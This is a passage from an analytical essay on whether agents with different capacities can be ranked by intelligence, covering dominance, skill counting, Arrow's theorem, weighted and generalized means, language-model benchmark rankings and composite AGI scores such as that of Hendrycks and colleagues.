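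Vagueness seems to fit Alexander's account best. If "intelligent" is a convenient summary of a list that nobody has written out in full, then people haven't settled how to apply it when two agents each do better on some items, and we don't need to posit a further relation between the agents to match that indecision. On this view, someone who calls Einstein smarter than Beethoven is using a loose word in one of several acceptable ways, and is wrong only if he adds that Beethoven's admirers are objectively mistaken. On Raz's view, the claim that Einstein is smarter is itself false.

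### Two thousand skills against one

People don't insist on strict dominance in ordinary life. They would still call Einstein more intelligent than a toddler who was better at hide-and-seek. If one exception is tolerable, we might rank agents by how many skills each is better at.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a brother and sister in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI. If he is a better composer than his sister but a worse novelist, they accept that it may be hard to say which of them is smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, they think it silly to insist that the two are equally smart or that they can't be compared.

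According to Sassoon and Fadlon, in *The role of dimensions in classification under predicates predicts their status*, earlier research suggests that we apply many adjectives with several dimensions by counting the dimensions on which something meets a standard. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that Sassoon has proposed such a rule for intelligence, on which a person is intelligent if they reach a certain standard on enough dimensions. They add that she has tentatively proposed that one person is at least as intelligent as another if they reach the standard on at least as many dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this second rule can conflict with dominance. If Einstein and the physics teacher both reach the standard in physics and riddles and both miss it in composing, the rule makes them equally intelligent, though Einstein is better at all three.

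Yudkowsky and Soares count leads instead of standards, so they avoid this objection. But before we can count skills, we have to decide what makes two skills different. The brother could divide composing into writing fugues, marches, waltzes and string quartets, then divide each by key and by instrument, and soon have two thousand skills of his own. His sister could divide writing novels into writing comic novels, sea stories and so on. Alexander's example of lifting an alligator on one foot in the Ozarks shows that we can divide strength the same way. Each division changes the score, even though neither sibling has become better at anything.

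We might try to prevent this by counting only skills that vary independently, so that writing fugues and writing waltzes would count as one skill if the same people were best at both. But this could shrink the sister's total as well as the brother's. Suppose every pair of her two thousand skills has a correlation of 0.5 in the general population. People's averages over all two thousand would then vary about as much as their averages over two independent tests, so by that measure she has about two skills. As Alexander says, a single word for a group of abilities is more useful when they correlate closely. Adding more victories to a short list also tells us less in that case.

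Even with an agreed list of skills, counting how many each agent wins can produce a cycle. Suppose that one skill ranks three agents in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two skills out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This is Condorcet's paradox, better known from elections. Requiring a larger majority doesn't rule it out. With 2,001 agents and 2,001 skills in the same rotating pattern, each agent beats the next on two thousand skills and loses on one, and the last agent beats the first by the same margin. Such a pattern is very unlikely where skills correlate positively, but it is possible. So if whoever is more intelligent than A must also be more intelligent than everyone below A, "more intelligent" can't mean winning by two thousand skills to one.

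D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss two theorems about rules that use only who is ahead on each dimension and treat all dimensions alike. May proved in 1952 that, given a few further conditions, the only such rule that ranks every pair is counting dimensions, which allows circles. Weymark proved in 1984 that if we forbid circles and allow unranked pairs, then under similar conditions the only such rule is dominance. D'Ambrosio and Hedden don't think either theorem settles how we should use ordinary adjectives, because there is no reason to treat all dimensions alike. Fairness requires giving voters equal votes, but it doesn't require giving hide-and-seek as much weight as physics.

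Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, describe something close to dominance that doesn't depend on counting skills. They consider every overall ranking a person could reasonably hold, given the different weights people might put on different qualities. One thing is better than another if every reasonable ranking places it higher, and "almost better" if nearly all of them do. They suggest that Einstein and Bach are hard to compare as geniuses, but that it is somewhat easier to place Einstein above Chopin, easier still to place him above Schumann, and very easy to place him above Salieri. Dividing composing into a thousand parts needn't affect this method, because it needn't change which overall rankings are reasonable. However, someone still has to judge which rankings are reasonable, and "almost better" can form cycles, just as majorities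 can.

The case of the two siblings is most convincing when the result doesn't depend on how we divide the skills. Any sensible list of skills puts Einstein far ahead of a toddler, whether arithmetic counts as one skill or four. But the total of two thousand is stipulated in the siblings' case, and we don't know whether it includes medicine and engineering or two thousand card games.

Besides counting skills, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't need to place ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies at exact levels of intelligence, because their book is about whether AI will surpass people at skills "of immense practical importance". This claim is easier to defend, but it replaces the number of skills with their importance. A sister who wins at two thousand card games is less useful to a patient with appendicitis than a brother whose only skill is surgery.

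## Can different capacities be weighted into one score?

If some capacities matter more than others, we can give each one a weight and combine an agent's levels into a *composite score*, a single number calculated by a stated rule. The simplest rule is a weighted average, which multiplies each level by its weight and adds the results.

Here are three people with invented scores out of 100.

| | Arithmetic | Remembering faces | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
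|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Ben | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 66 |
| Cal | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 48 |

Dominance ranks only one of the three pairs, placing Ben above Cal. A composite score ranks all three, because any two numbers can be compared. But with their abilities unchanged, Ben comes first if the weights are equal, and Ann comes first if arithmetic has 0.6 of the total weight. Their order switches at 7/13, or about 0.54.

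At a weight of 7/13, Ann and Ben tie, and one extra mark would put either of them ahead. Most people wouldn't call Einstein or Beethoven the more intelligent because he solved one more riddle, so a composite score ranks some people whom the ordinary use of "intelligent" leaves unranked.

The result also depends on how we mark each test. If we replace every arithmetic score *x* with *x*²/100, everyone keeps the same rank in arithmetic, but Ann's 90 becomes 81 and Ben's 60 becomes 36. With equal weights, Ann is now ahead, averaging 60.5 to Ben's 55.5.

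We can also combine scores by multiplying them instead of adding. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss a rule that raises each score to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Ann gets 65.1 and Ben gets 65.6, so Ben is ahead, although Ann was ahead when we added using the same weights.

### The decathlon

The decathlon is a composite score that athletes take seriously. They compete in ten running, jumping and throwing events, and a formula turns each result into points. For a time of *T* seconds in the 100 metres,

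points = 25.4347 × (18 − *T*)^1.81.

In the 100 metres, a runner who takes 18 seconds gets no points, and because the exponent is greater than 1, each tenth of a second saved is worth more to a fast runner than to a slow one. Improving from 10.5 to 10.4 seconds earns about 24 points. The other events use the same formula with different constants. In the 1,500 metres, a runner with a time of about four and a half minutes would have to save between three and four seconds to earn as much. Athletics officials chose this exchange rate and could have chosen a different one.

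A change to the decathlon scoring tables in 1985 broke a tie for the world record. Jürgen Hingsen had scored a record 8,798 points in June 1984, and Daley Thompson scored 8,797 at the Olympics that August. Officials later re-read a photograph of Thompson's hurdles race and gave him one more point, which tied the record. Under the new tables, Thompson's results were worth 8,847 points and Hingsen's 8,832, so Thompson held the record alone.

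Such changes don't alter who wins when the contest isn't close. Jim Thorpe won the 1912 Olympic decathlon by nearly 700 points under the rules of the time, and his results would still put him hundreds of points ahead on today's tables.

No official table sets the weights for athleticism. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that agility might count for less than speed and endurance in a horse but for more in a basketball player. A horse and a person could then match on every dimension without being equally athletic. If weights can depend on the kind of agent, we need a further reason for applying one set of weights to both. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that we can avoid the problem by requiring agents that match on every dimension to be equal overall.

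### Arrow's theorem

Decathlon officials can measure performances with stopwatches and tape measures, but musicians may agree that one composer is better than another without being able to say by how much. If we know only how the agents rank on each capacity, can we combine those rankings into one overall ranking?

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied the same problem for elections in 1951, where each voter ranks the candidates and a rule has to turn the voters' rankings into a ranking for society. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replaced the voters with the criteria by which scientists judge theories, such as simplicity and accuracy. Replacing them with capacities gives these conditions:

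- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a complete ordering of the agents, without cycles, whatever order they come in on each capacity.
- **Weak Pareto.** An agent who is better than another at every capacity ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of two agents depends only on how those two compare on each capacity, and not on any third agent.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no capacity such that whoever is better at it always ranks higher overall.

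Arrow proved that if there are at least three agents, no rule based only on rank orders meets all four conditions.

The case of two capacities shows why. Suppose that Einstein is better at physics and Beethoven at composing, and that our rule ranks Einstein higher. Suppose also that Carl, a minor composer, composes better than Einstein but is worse than Beethoven at both, so Beethoven ranks above him. Einstein ranks above Beethoven, so he must also rank above Carl. By independence, Einstein ranks above Carl whenever he is better at physics and worse at composing, regardless of how Beethoven compares with them.

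Repeating this step with the three men in other positions shows that the rule must follow the physics ranking for every pair on which the two capacities disagree, which makes physics a dictator. If the rule ranks Beethoven above Einstein at the start, the same argument makes composing the dictator. The rule can't tie the two men either. Einstein would still have to rank above Carl, so the rule would have to follow physics for every pair, including Einstein and Beethoven, which contradicts the tie.

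With three capacities, we might rank one agent above another if it does better on at least two. But this can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such a cycle among three language models that had answered questions on formal logic. The most recent of these models was from 2024.

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
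|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Three language models can form a cycle when compared on accuracy, time and answer length, with less time and shorter answers counted as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They searched many combinations of models and measures, so this result doesn't show that most sets of three models form a cycle.

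Arrow's theorem shows that any method of getting a complete ordering of three or more agents from rank orders alone must either break independence or let one capacity override the others. This limit doesn't apply to comparisons of two agents, since a majority of capacities can't produce a cycle between two. The theorem also doesn't rule out weighted averages like Ann's and Ben's, which use the size of each person's lead as well as who is ahead.

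We could give up non-dictatorship, but the result would be unattractive. For example, if we ranked people by arithmetic and used their memory for faces only to break ties, Ann would rank above someone who scored 89 in arithmetic and 100 in remembering faces.

### Measuring more than rank order

Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that richer measurements can avoid Arrow's result, but knowing the size of the gaps on each capacity separately is not enough. If Ann is 30 points ahead in arithmetic and Ben is 35 points ahead in remembering faces, we can't say whose lead is larger unless points on the two tests are comparable. When they are, a weighted sum can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

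One way to compare the two leads is to measure both in standard deviations, but these depend on which population we test. Suppose the standard deviation in some population is 10 points for arithmetic and 15 for faces. Ann's lead is then 3 standard deviations and Ben's is about 2.3, so Ann comes out ahead with equal weights. In a population with these figures reversed, her lead is 2 and his is 3.5, so Ben comes out ahead.

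Another way is to compare percentage differences, which requires scales with a true zero, such as the weight a person can lift. Ann's arithmetic score is 50% higher than Ben's, and his score for faces is 87.5% higher than hers. If both tests had a true zero, we could multiply the scores, and this too can meet Arrow's conditions as long as no score is negative. But most exams have no true zero. Someone who gets no marks on a hard arithmetic paper may still be able to add, so a score of 90 need not represent 1.5 times the ability of a score of 60.

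Okasha is fairly optimistic about such comparisons in science, where a statistician can count the parameters in a hypothesis and calculate how well it fits the data. He admits that we may only be able to rank theories on other criteria, such as fruitfulness. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes to avoid the impossibility by using a shared vocabulary to judge theories on different criteria. For people, this would mean calling one person's physics and another's composing "excellent" in the same sense. Whoever applies the vocabulary would have to decide how good a composer must be to match an excellent physicist.

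Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, are more doubtful that we can compare levels on different dimensions. They find it nonsensical to compare how courageous a person is with how honest she is. They also point out that the dimensions of one concept may need different types of scale. We can measure agents' reaction times in milliseconds, for example, but we may only be able to rank agents as composers. To put both on the same type of scale, we could reduce the times to a rank order, or give each composer a point for every composer ranked below them, as if the places were evenly spaced. Hedden and Nebel see problems with both methods, because the first ignores useful information and the second adds information arbitrarily.

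Suppose the dimensions fall into two or more groups, and we can't compare a level in one group with a level in another. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that any rule for ranking agents by their scores must then ignore every group except one, even for breaking ties, if it satisfies several plausible conditions. One of these conditions, continuity, requires that a sufficiently small change in the scores never reverses a strict ranking.

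Hedden and Nebel consider dropping continuity, but they think challenging the theorem's assumptions about measurement is more promising. The theorem requires the overall ranking to stay the same when we change the scale of one group but not the others. This requirement is more questionable than it sounds, because we can adjust the weights when we change the scale. If a composite score includes reaction times and we switch from milliseconds to seconds, we can keep the same ranking by multiplying their weight by 1,000. The ranking changes only if we choose to keep the old weight with the new unit.

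Arrow's theorem implies that there are no acceptable rules, but these escapes from it leave us with many. Okasha connects this with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists agree on what makes a theory good but can reasonably weight accuracy, simplicity and the rest differently, which leaves too many acceptable ways to choose between theories. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's result brings back Kuhn's problem, because richer measurements make it possible to combine criteria but don't determine how. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reach a similar conclusion about adjectives. Even if we agree to use a weighted sum, infinitely many sets of weights remain.

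### Keeping what every reasonable weighting agrees on

We can also accept an incomplete ordering and follow Hájek and Rabinowicz in ranking one agent above another only if the first scores higher under every reasonable weighting. Suppose people agree only that the weight of arithmetic should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Then neither Ann nor Ben ranks above the other, because their order changes at 0.54. Ann still ranks above Cal, although he remembers faces slightly better, because she scores higher whenever arithmetic has a weight above 1/9.

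| Weights allowed for arithmetic | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Ben above Ann, Ben above Cal, Ann above Cal |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Ben above Cal, Ann above Cal |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Ben above Cal |

Allowing every weight gives the same ranking as dominance here, and allowing only one gives a complete ordering. If we instead set limits on the weights, without choosing exact values, we can call Einstein more intelligent than a toddler who is better at hide-and-seek without having to rank Einstein against Beethoven. We still have to defend those limits, since anyone who thinks arithmetic deserves a weight below 1/9 will rank Cal above Ann.

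### Rankings of AI models

AI researchers face the same problem whenever they rank models tested on many tasks. The makers of these collections of tasks, called benchmarks, have usually ranked models by their average score. Differences in how tasks are scored then affect the ranking, and a few unusual tasks can dominate it.

Two papers from 2022 proposed replacing the average with methods from voting theory. *What are the best systems?*, by Colombo and colleagues, used the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings on the separate tasks. In their experiments, it was more robust than the average and led to different conclusions about which systems were best. *Vote'n'Rank* also treated tasks as voters and offered eight rules for combining their rankings, though researchers must still choose which rule to use.

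Arrow's theorem applies to these methods if they use only rank orders. One common method averages each model's places. This never produces a cycle, but it breaks independence. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by accuracy, time and length, and Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude-3-Opus down one place in the time ranking without moving GPT-3.5. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude-3-Opus fifth. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

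Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to show a trade-off between how diverse a benchmark's tasks are and how stable its rankings are. When models are ranked by their average place across tasks, adding a third model can reverse the order of two others only if each of the two is ahead on some tasks. If one is ahead on every task, a new model that pushes it down a place also pushes the other down. Tasks that all rank the models alike would give a very stable ranking, but any one of them would be enough to produce it. A benchmark of very different tasks shows more about what each model can do, but its overall ranking depends more on which other models are included.

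Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which the disagreement between measures is limited enough to avoid both problems. One is *single-peakedness*, where the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With a small, a medium and a large model in a line, the large one may rank first on accuracy, the small one on speed and the medium one on value for money. The medium model is never last, because it either comes first or lies between the top model and the remaining one. In the formal logic cycle, by contrast, each model was last on one measure: GPT-3.5 on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length. If every set of three models includes one that no measure ranks last, no such cycle can arise, and majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

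Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them (about 41%). So a well-behaved ranking is sometimes available, but researchers have to check each case. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that, for people, we might not mind if our rule for "intelligent" failed for someone with superb verbal ability and terrible spatial reasoning, since such people are probably rare. However, they note that ruling out a few unlikely profiles may not be enough, because versions of Arrow's theorem hold under weaker assumptions about which profiles are possible.

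Even a consistent majority ranking depends on how finely we divide the measures, as it did for the brother and sister. Whoever chooses the measures therefore also chooses weights, even if unintentionally.

### Who may set the weights?

Decathletes accept the points table before they compete, but people have no comparable agreement about how to score intelligence. An employer can sometimes choose weights based on what a job requires. A firm that needs a receptionist who also keeps the accounts can estimate how much money it loses when someone makes an arithmetic error or fails to recognize a client, which gives the two tests the common unit they lacked. But the resulting score ranks Ann and Ben only by how useful they would be to this firm, and another firm may need different weights because its costs differ.

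Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, accepts that everyday judgements of intelligence depend on who makes them. In his view, to be intelligent is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter thinks worth solving. An interpreter is anyone who judges how smart someone is, such as a teacher or a parent. Interpreters can disagree about which capacities to include and how much weight to give each.

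One of his examples comes from Usenge in Kenya, where more than 95% of children suffer from parasitic illnesses. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested the children's knowledge of herbal medicines and gave them standard intelligence tests. This knowledge did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with English vocabulary, which the children learn in school. Many families there don't particularly value Western schooling, and some people refuse to take studious children as apprentices.

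Curry imagines a teacher from San Jose who considers an Usenge child unintelligent, while the child's uncle considers her smart. Curry holds that neither is wrong. In his view, the child is intelligent for her uncle and unintelligent for the teacher, and both are objective facts because each depends on what she can do. The two adults could agree on which remedies she knows and which English words she doesn't, and still judge her intelligence differently.

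One objection is that rankings then change with the interpreter, so "she is smarter than her brother" is incomplete until we add "for her uncle". The teacher and the uncle think they disagree, but on Curry's account both can be right. Someone could also choose problems that favor the agent they want to win. A chess enthusiast who thought only chess problems were worth solving would rank a chess program above Einstein, and on Curry's account that ranking would be correct for the enthusiast.

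Curry replies that his view doesn't allow "literally anything". A judgement that ignores how well people solve intellectual problems isn't about intelligence, so valuing height can't make a tall man smarter. He adds that many people, perhaps all, count both giving correct answers to familiar problems and learning quickly to solve new ones as part of intelligence. This overlap explains why interpreters with very different standards would agree about Einstein and a toddler. But his reply doesn't rule out the chess enthusiast, who cares about solving intellectual problems but counts very few of them.

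If we require all reasonable weightings to agree, we can dismiss the enthusiast, provided we can explain why counting only chess is unreasonable. The uncle is harder to dismiss. Where almost every child is ill, counting knowledge of which plant to use is at least as sensible as counting English vocabulary. If both his standards and the teacher's are reasonable, the method cannot rank the child against a classmate who reads well but knows no remedies, whereas Curry would say that she is smarter by her uncle's standards and less smart by the teacher's.

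## What changes when one agent lacks a capacity altogether?

The Usenge child's classmate who knows no herbal remedies would score zero on a test of them. That classmate could learn a few in an afternoon, but a fish could not take the test at all. A weighted average requires a number for every capacity, and entering 0 for both the classmate and the fish hides this difference.

### Four ways to score zero

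A score of zero can come about in at least four ways, and each belongs in a comparison differently.

- The agent has the capacity at a very low level. A child in her first year of school may get no marks on a hard arithmetic paper and still be able to add two and three. An easier paper would show her level, which we can then compare like any other.
- The agent lacks the capacity. A forklift cannot box, however weak its opponent and however long it practises. We can rank this below every level of boxing, but nothing tells us how far below, so the entry should stay "none" unless a formula demands a number.
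- We cannot pose the task to the agent. A fish that leaves a written riddle unanswered shows that it can't read, which tells us nothing about whether it can reason. The riddle should go down as a blank. We can then drop it for both agents, or find a task that a fish can attempt, such as remembering where food appeared.
- Something hides the capacity. A mathematician who can neither move nor speak would hand in an empty exam paper. We should test her some other way, perhaps by following her eye movements, and treat her level as unknown until we have done so.

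The purpose of the comparison determines whether a missing limb hides a capacity or removes it. A surgeon who loses her hands still knows how to operate, so she might win a comparison of surgical knowledge. But a hospital that needs someone to operate tomorrow has to count her as unable to do it.

Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, doubts that we can always separate the mind from its equipment in this way. He treats the body as part of the system that does the thinking, so agents with different bodies have different cognitive capacities. If he is right, a fish has no human abilities that a better test would reveal, and more of its zero scores reflect capacities it lacks.

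### When an absence leaves the order intact

Missing capacities don't by themselves prevent a ranking. If lacking a capacity counts as lower than having it at any level, the definition of dominance still applies. Suppose Dora can add, solve riddles and read, while Eli can only add and solve riddles. If Dora is at least as good as Eli at adding and riddles, she dominates him, because she can also read. The same holds however many capacities Eli lacks, provided he has none that Dora lacks and isn't better at any they share. Einstein dominates a toddler who can't read in this way.

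A terrible driver has more driving ability than a person who can't drive, even though he is more dangerous. A little ability can be worse than none in this sense, and the danger is a good reason to keep him off the road.

We can no longer rank one agent above the other when the agent with fewer capacities is better at one of those it has. A chess engine cannot hold a conversation or cook a meal, but it beats every human at chess. If we also count examining millions of positions in a second as a capacity, the engine and the person each have a capacity that the other lacks entirely.

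Comparing a chess engine with a person is harder than comparing Einstein with Beethoven. The decathlon's points table sets how much small improvements in different events count relative to each other, but a chess engine has no conversational ability to raise or lower by a small step. To put the engine and the person on one scale, we would have to decide how much the whole jump from no conversational ability to some should count.

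### What should an average do with a zero?

A hypothetical person scores 0.6 out of 1 on each of four capacities, and a hypothetical machine scores 0.9 on three of them and lacks the fourth, which we score as 0. We could combine each agent's scores by taking the arithmetic mean, which is their equally weighted average; the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product; or the lowest score.

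| Rule | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| Geometric mean | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0 |

The machine wins by the first rule and loses by the other two, although all three treat the four capacities alike. Changing the weights matters much less than changing the rule. With an arithmetic mean, the machine stays ahead unless the missing capacity has more than a third of the total weight. With a geometric mean, the machine scores zero whether that capacity's weight is 1% or 50%. If the weights are equal, the machine would need about 0.18 on the fourth capacity to match the person's geometric mean.

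Adding makes sense for capacities that serve separate tasks, while multiplying makes sense for capacities that a single task requires together. A pupil who is good at French can make up for poor marks in history, because nobody needs French to pass history. A surgeon's knowledge can't make up for blindness, because an operation takes both knowledge and sight. Most agents use their capacities in both ways, which is a reason to doubt that either rule is right for intelligence as a whole.

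Multiplying also makes the result depend heavily on which capacities are on the list. If we add echolocation, which bats use to navigate, Einstein and a toddler both score zero overall, even though Einstein is ahead on everything else. The rule makes sense only if no intelligent agent could do without any of the listed capacities, and someone has to justify including each one.

### Ten domains and a missing memory

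These choices affect a well-known attempt to measure how close AI is to human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification psychologists built by applying factor analysis to about a century of mental tests. The list has ten domains, each worth ten points out of a hundred.

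| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 in seven domains and level with it in three, so we can rank the two models without deciding how much each domain should count. We can do this even though they have different capacities and both lack one that people have.

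A zero for GPT-4 can mean either very little ability or none. Hendrycks and colleagues call its on-the-spot reasoning "negligible", which suggests a very low level, but they found no ability at all in vision and hearing. One of their speed tests is to pick out the angriest of several voices, which a model that takes in no sound can't attempt, however fast it works. GPT-4 therefore loses points for its deafness under hearing, speed and working memory, which includes remembering sounds. Even without the speed tests, up to 28 of the 100 points depend on seeing or hearing.

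Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain what one has recently learned, such as the name of somebody met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its absence to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the situation in every interaction. Yet lacking it lowers the total by only ten points, so a model with perfect marks elsewhere would score 90%. They warn that such a total would be misleading and recommend publishing the whole profile with it. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits the lowest-score rule better than the sum they use.

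Missing one domain lowers a system's score by only ten points, but it disqualifies the system as AGI however well it does in the others, because only a score of 100% counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, concludes that the tested systems fail for this reason, since the definition requires a system to match an educated adult in every domain.

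#### Changing the list or the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that this removes six domains from one version of the human model, including smell, touch and the control of movement. If these had been included with equal weight and GPT-5 had scored zero on all six, its total would have been about 36% instead of 57%.

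Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He thinks a zero for memory should lower the overall score more than a zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, while a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He proposes weights based on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and on which abilities depend on others.

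His illustrative weights barely achieve this. Memory storage gets 7% and speed gets 6%, so a zero for memory lowers the total only slightly more than a zero for speed, and by less than the 10% it would under equal weights. Reasoning gets 14%, and knowledge and mathematics get 13% each. With these weights, the ten scores above give GPT-5 a total of about 64% instead of 57%. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point that other researchers may revise, but the problem isn't limited to these numbers. Correlations among people show how abilities vary together in a population where almost everyone can form new memories, so they don't show what happens to an agent that can't.

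#### Changing the rule

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the equal weights and changes the rule. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Here *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as *p* approaches −∞ it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

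| | Arithmetic | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is a point higher here than in the original scores. The order of the models never reverses, as we should expect when one dominates the other, though the harmonic mean ties them at zero. But the distance to 100 changes a lot, with GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI in the first column and less than a quarter of the way in the last.

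GPT-5 has a zero for memory, and any product with a zero in it is zero, so its geometric mean would be 0 if the zero were kept. Fourati gets 16 by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks, which can stand for the smallest competence that a test could detect. Using one hundredth instead would give about 39. The three results differ only in the number used for "none". If GPT-5 lacks the capacity, any positive number gives it credit for something it doesn't have. If it has a trace of the capacity, the result depends heavily on the size of that trace, which nobody has measured.

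The result also depends on how finely we divide the list of capacities. A single score for a broad domain can hide a missing skill, but almost anyone will score zero on something if the list of narrow skills is long enough. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the separate tests within each domain, GPT-4's general knowledge score fell from 80 to about 6 because it had a zero for culture, despite full marks for common sense, science, social science and history. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19, or to about 5 without weighting, because it failed to infer the changing rule in a card-sorting test.

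Fourati justifies multiplying by arguing that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. The paper also supports this by comparing its scores with results on hard benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that tests reasoning about unfamiliar problems, versions of GPT-5 solved between about 10% and 18%, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because a share of puzzles solved and a composite of ten domains have no common unit, so the figures could be close by coincidence. A model can also solve such puzzles without remembering anything from one day to the next, so its failures on them don't show that a missing long-term memory is the cause.

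*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and his coauthors, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and his coauthors say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not an ordinary graduate. Without scores for ordinary adults, we can't say how many of them GPT-5 would beat. In August 2026, the Hendrycks team's website still gave the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though newer models had replaced both, so the zero for memory may no longer describe the best systems.

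### When do notes count as memory?

An agent that lacks a capacity can sometimes do the same work in another way. For example, a forgetful person can keep a diary. A language model can reread earlier conversations if they fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and it can use a search tool to look up facts it would otherwise get wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and they aren't enough for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can find a document, but in their view it can't replace a memory that grows with the agent's own experience.

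Reynolds accepts some aids but not others, and proposes to tell them apart by weakening the aid and then removing it. He imagines two systems that both score 80% on recalling information. The first relies on text stored in its context window, and its score falls to 45% when the window shrinks and 20% when the stored text is removed. The second uses a search tool, and its score falls to 70% when part of the database is corrupt and 65% without the tool. The second system has an ability that the tool improves, which Reynolds calls compensation. The first system's score mostly measured the stored text, and he thinks evaluators should give it credit only for what it can still do when the aid is weakened or removed.

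The test works less well for aids that reveal a capacity. A very short-sighted person may be unable to read a word without her glasses, so she would fail the test as badly as the first system. But she knows how to read, and the glasses only let her use that skill, so hers is a case of hidden capacity. A phone that read the page aloud to an illiterate man would be doing the reading for him. Both people would score zero without the aid, so we also have to ask which part of the work the aid was doing.

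Whether borrowed work should count depends again on what we want to know. A firm choosing between a clerk and a program for its bookkeeping has no reason to take away the program's database or the clerk's calculator. A psychologist measuring how much each can remember has to take both away. In either case, the same rules should apply to both. If the program may search the web during a general knowledge quiz, the person competing against it should be allowed to as well.

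A substitute also deserves credit only for the tasks on which it works. Notes can replace memory for an address or a shopping list, but they are a poor replacement for practice. A violinist's diary could record every lesson she has had and still not enable a reader to play. Similarly, if a model completes an afternoon's work with the help of a long context, we still don't know how it would manage a job lasting six months.

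### What makes a comparison fair?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, holds that even a complete record of two agents' skills would not show which was more intelligent. Engineers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a machine by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that would also have served for other things, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't assume the same of a chess program. He therefore proposes to compare how efficiently agents learn, and sets three conditions:

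1. The agents must be able to learn the same range of tasks.
2. They must both be able to reach a chosen level of skill at those tasks.
3. They must start with similar knowledge.

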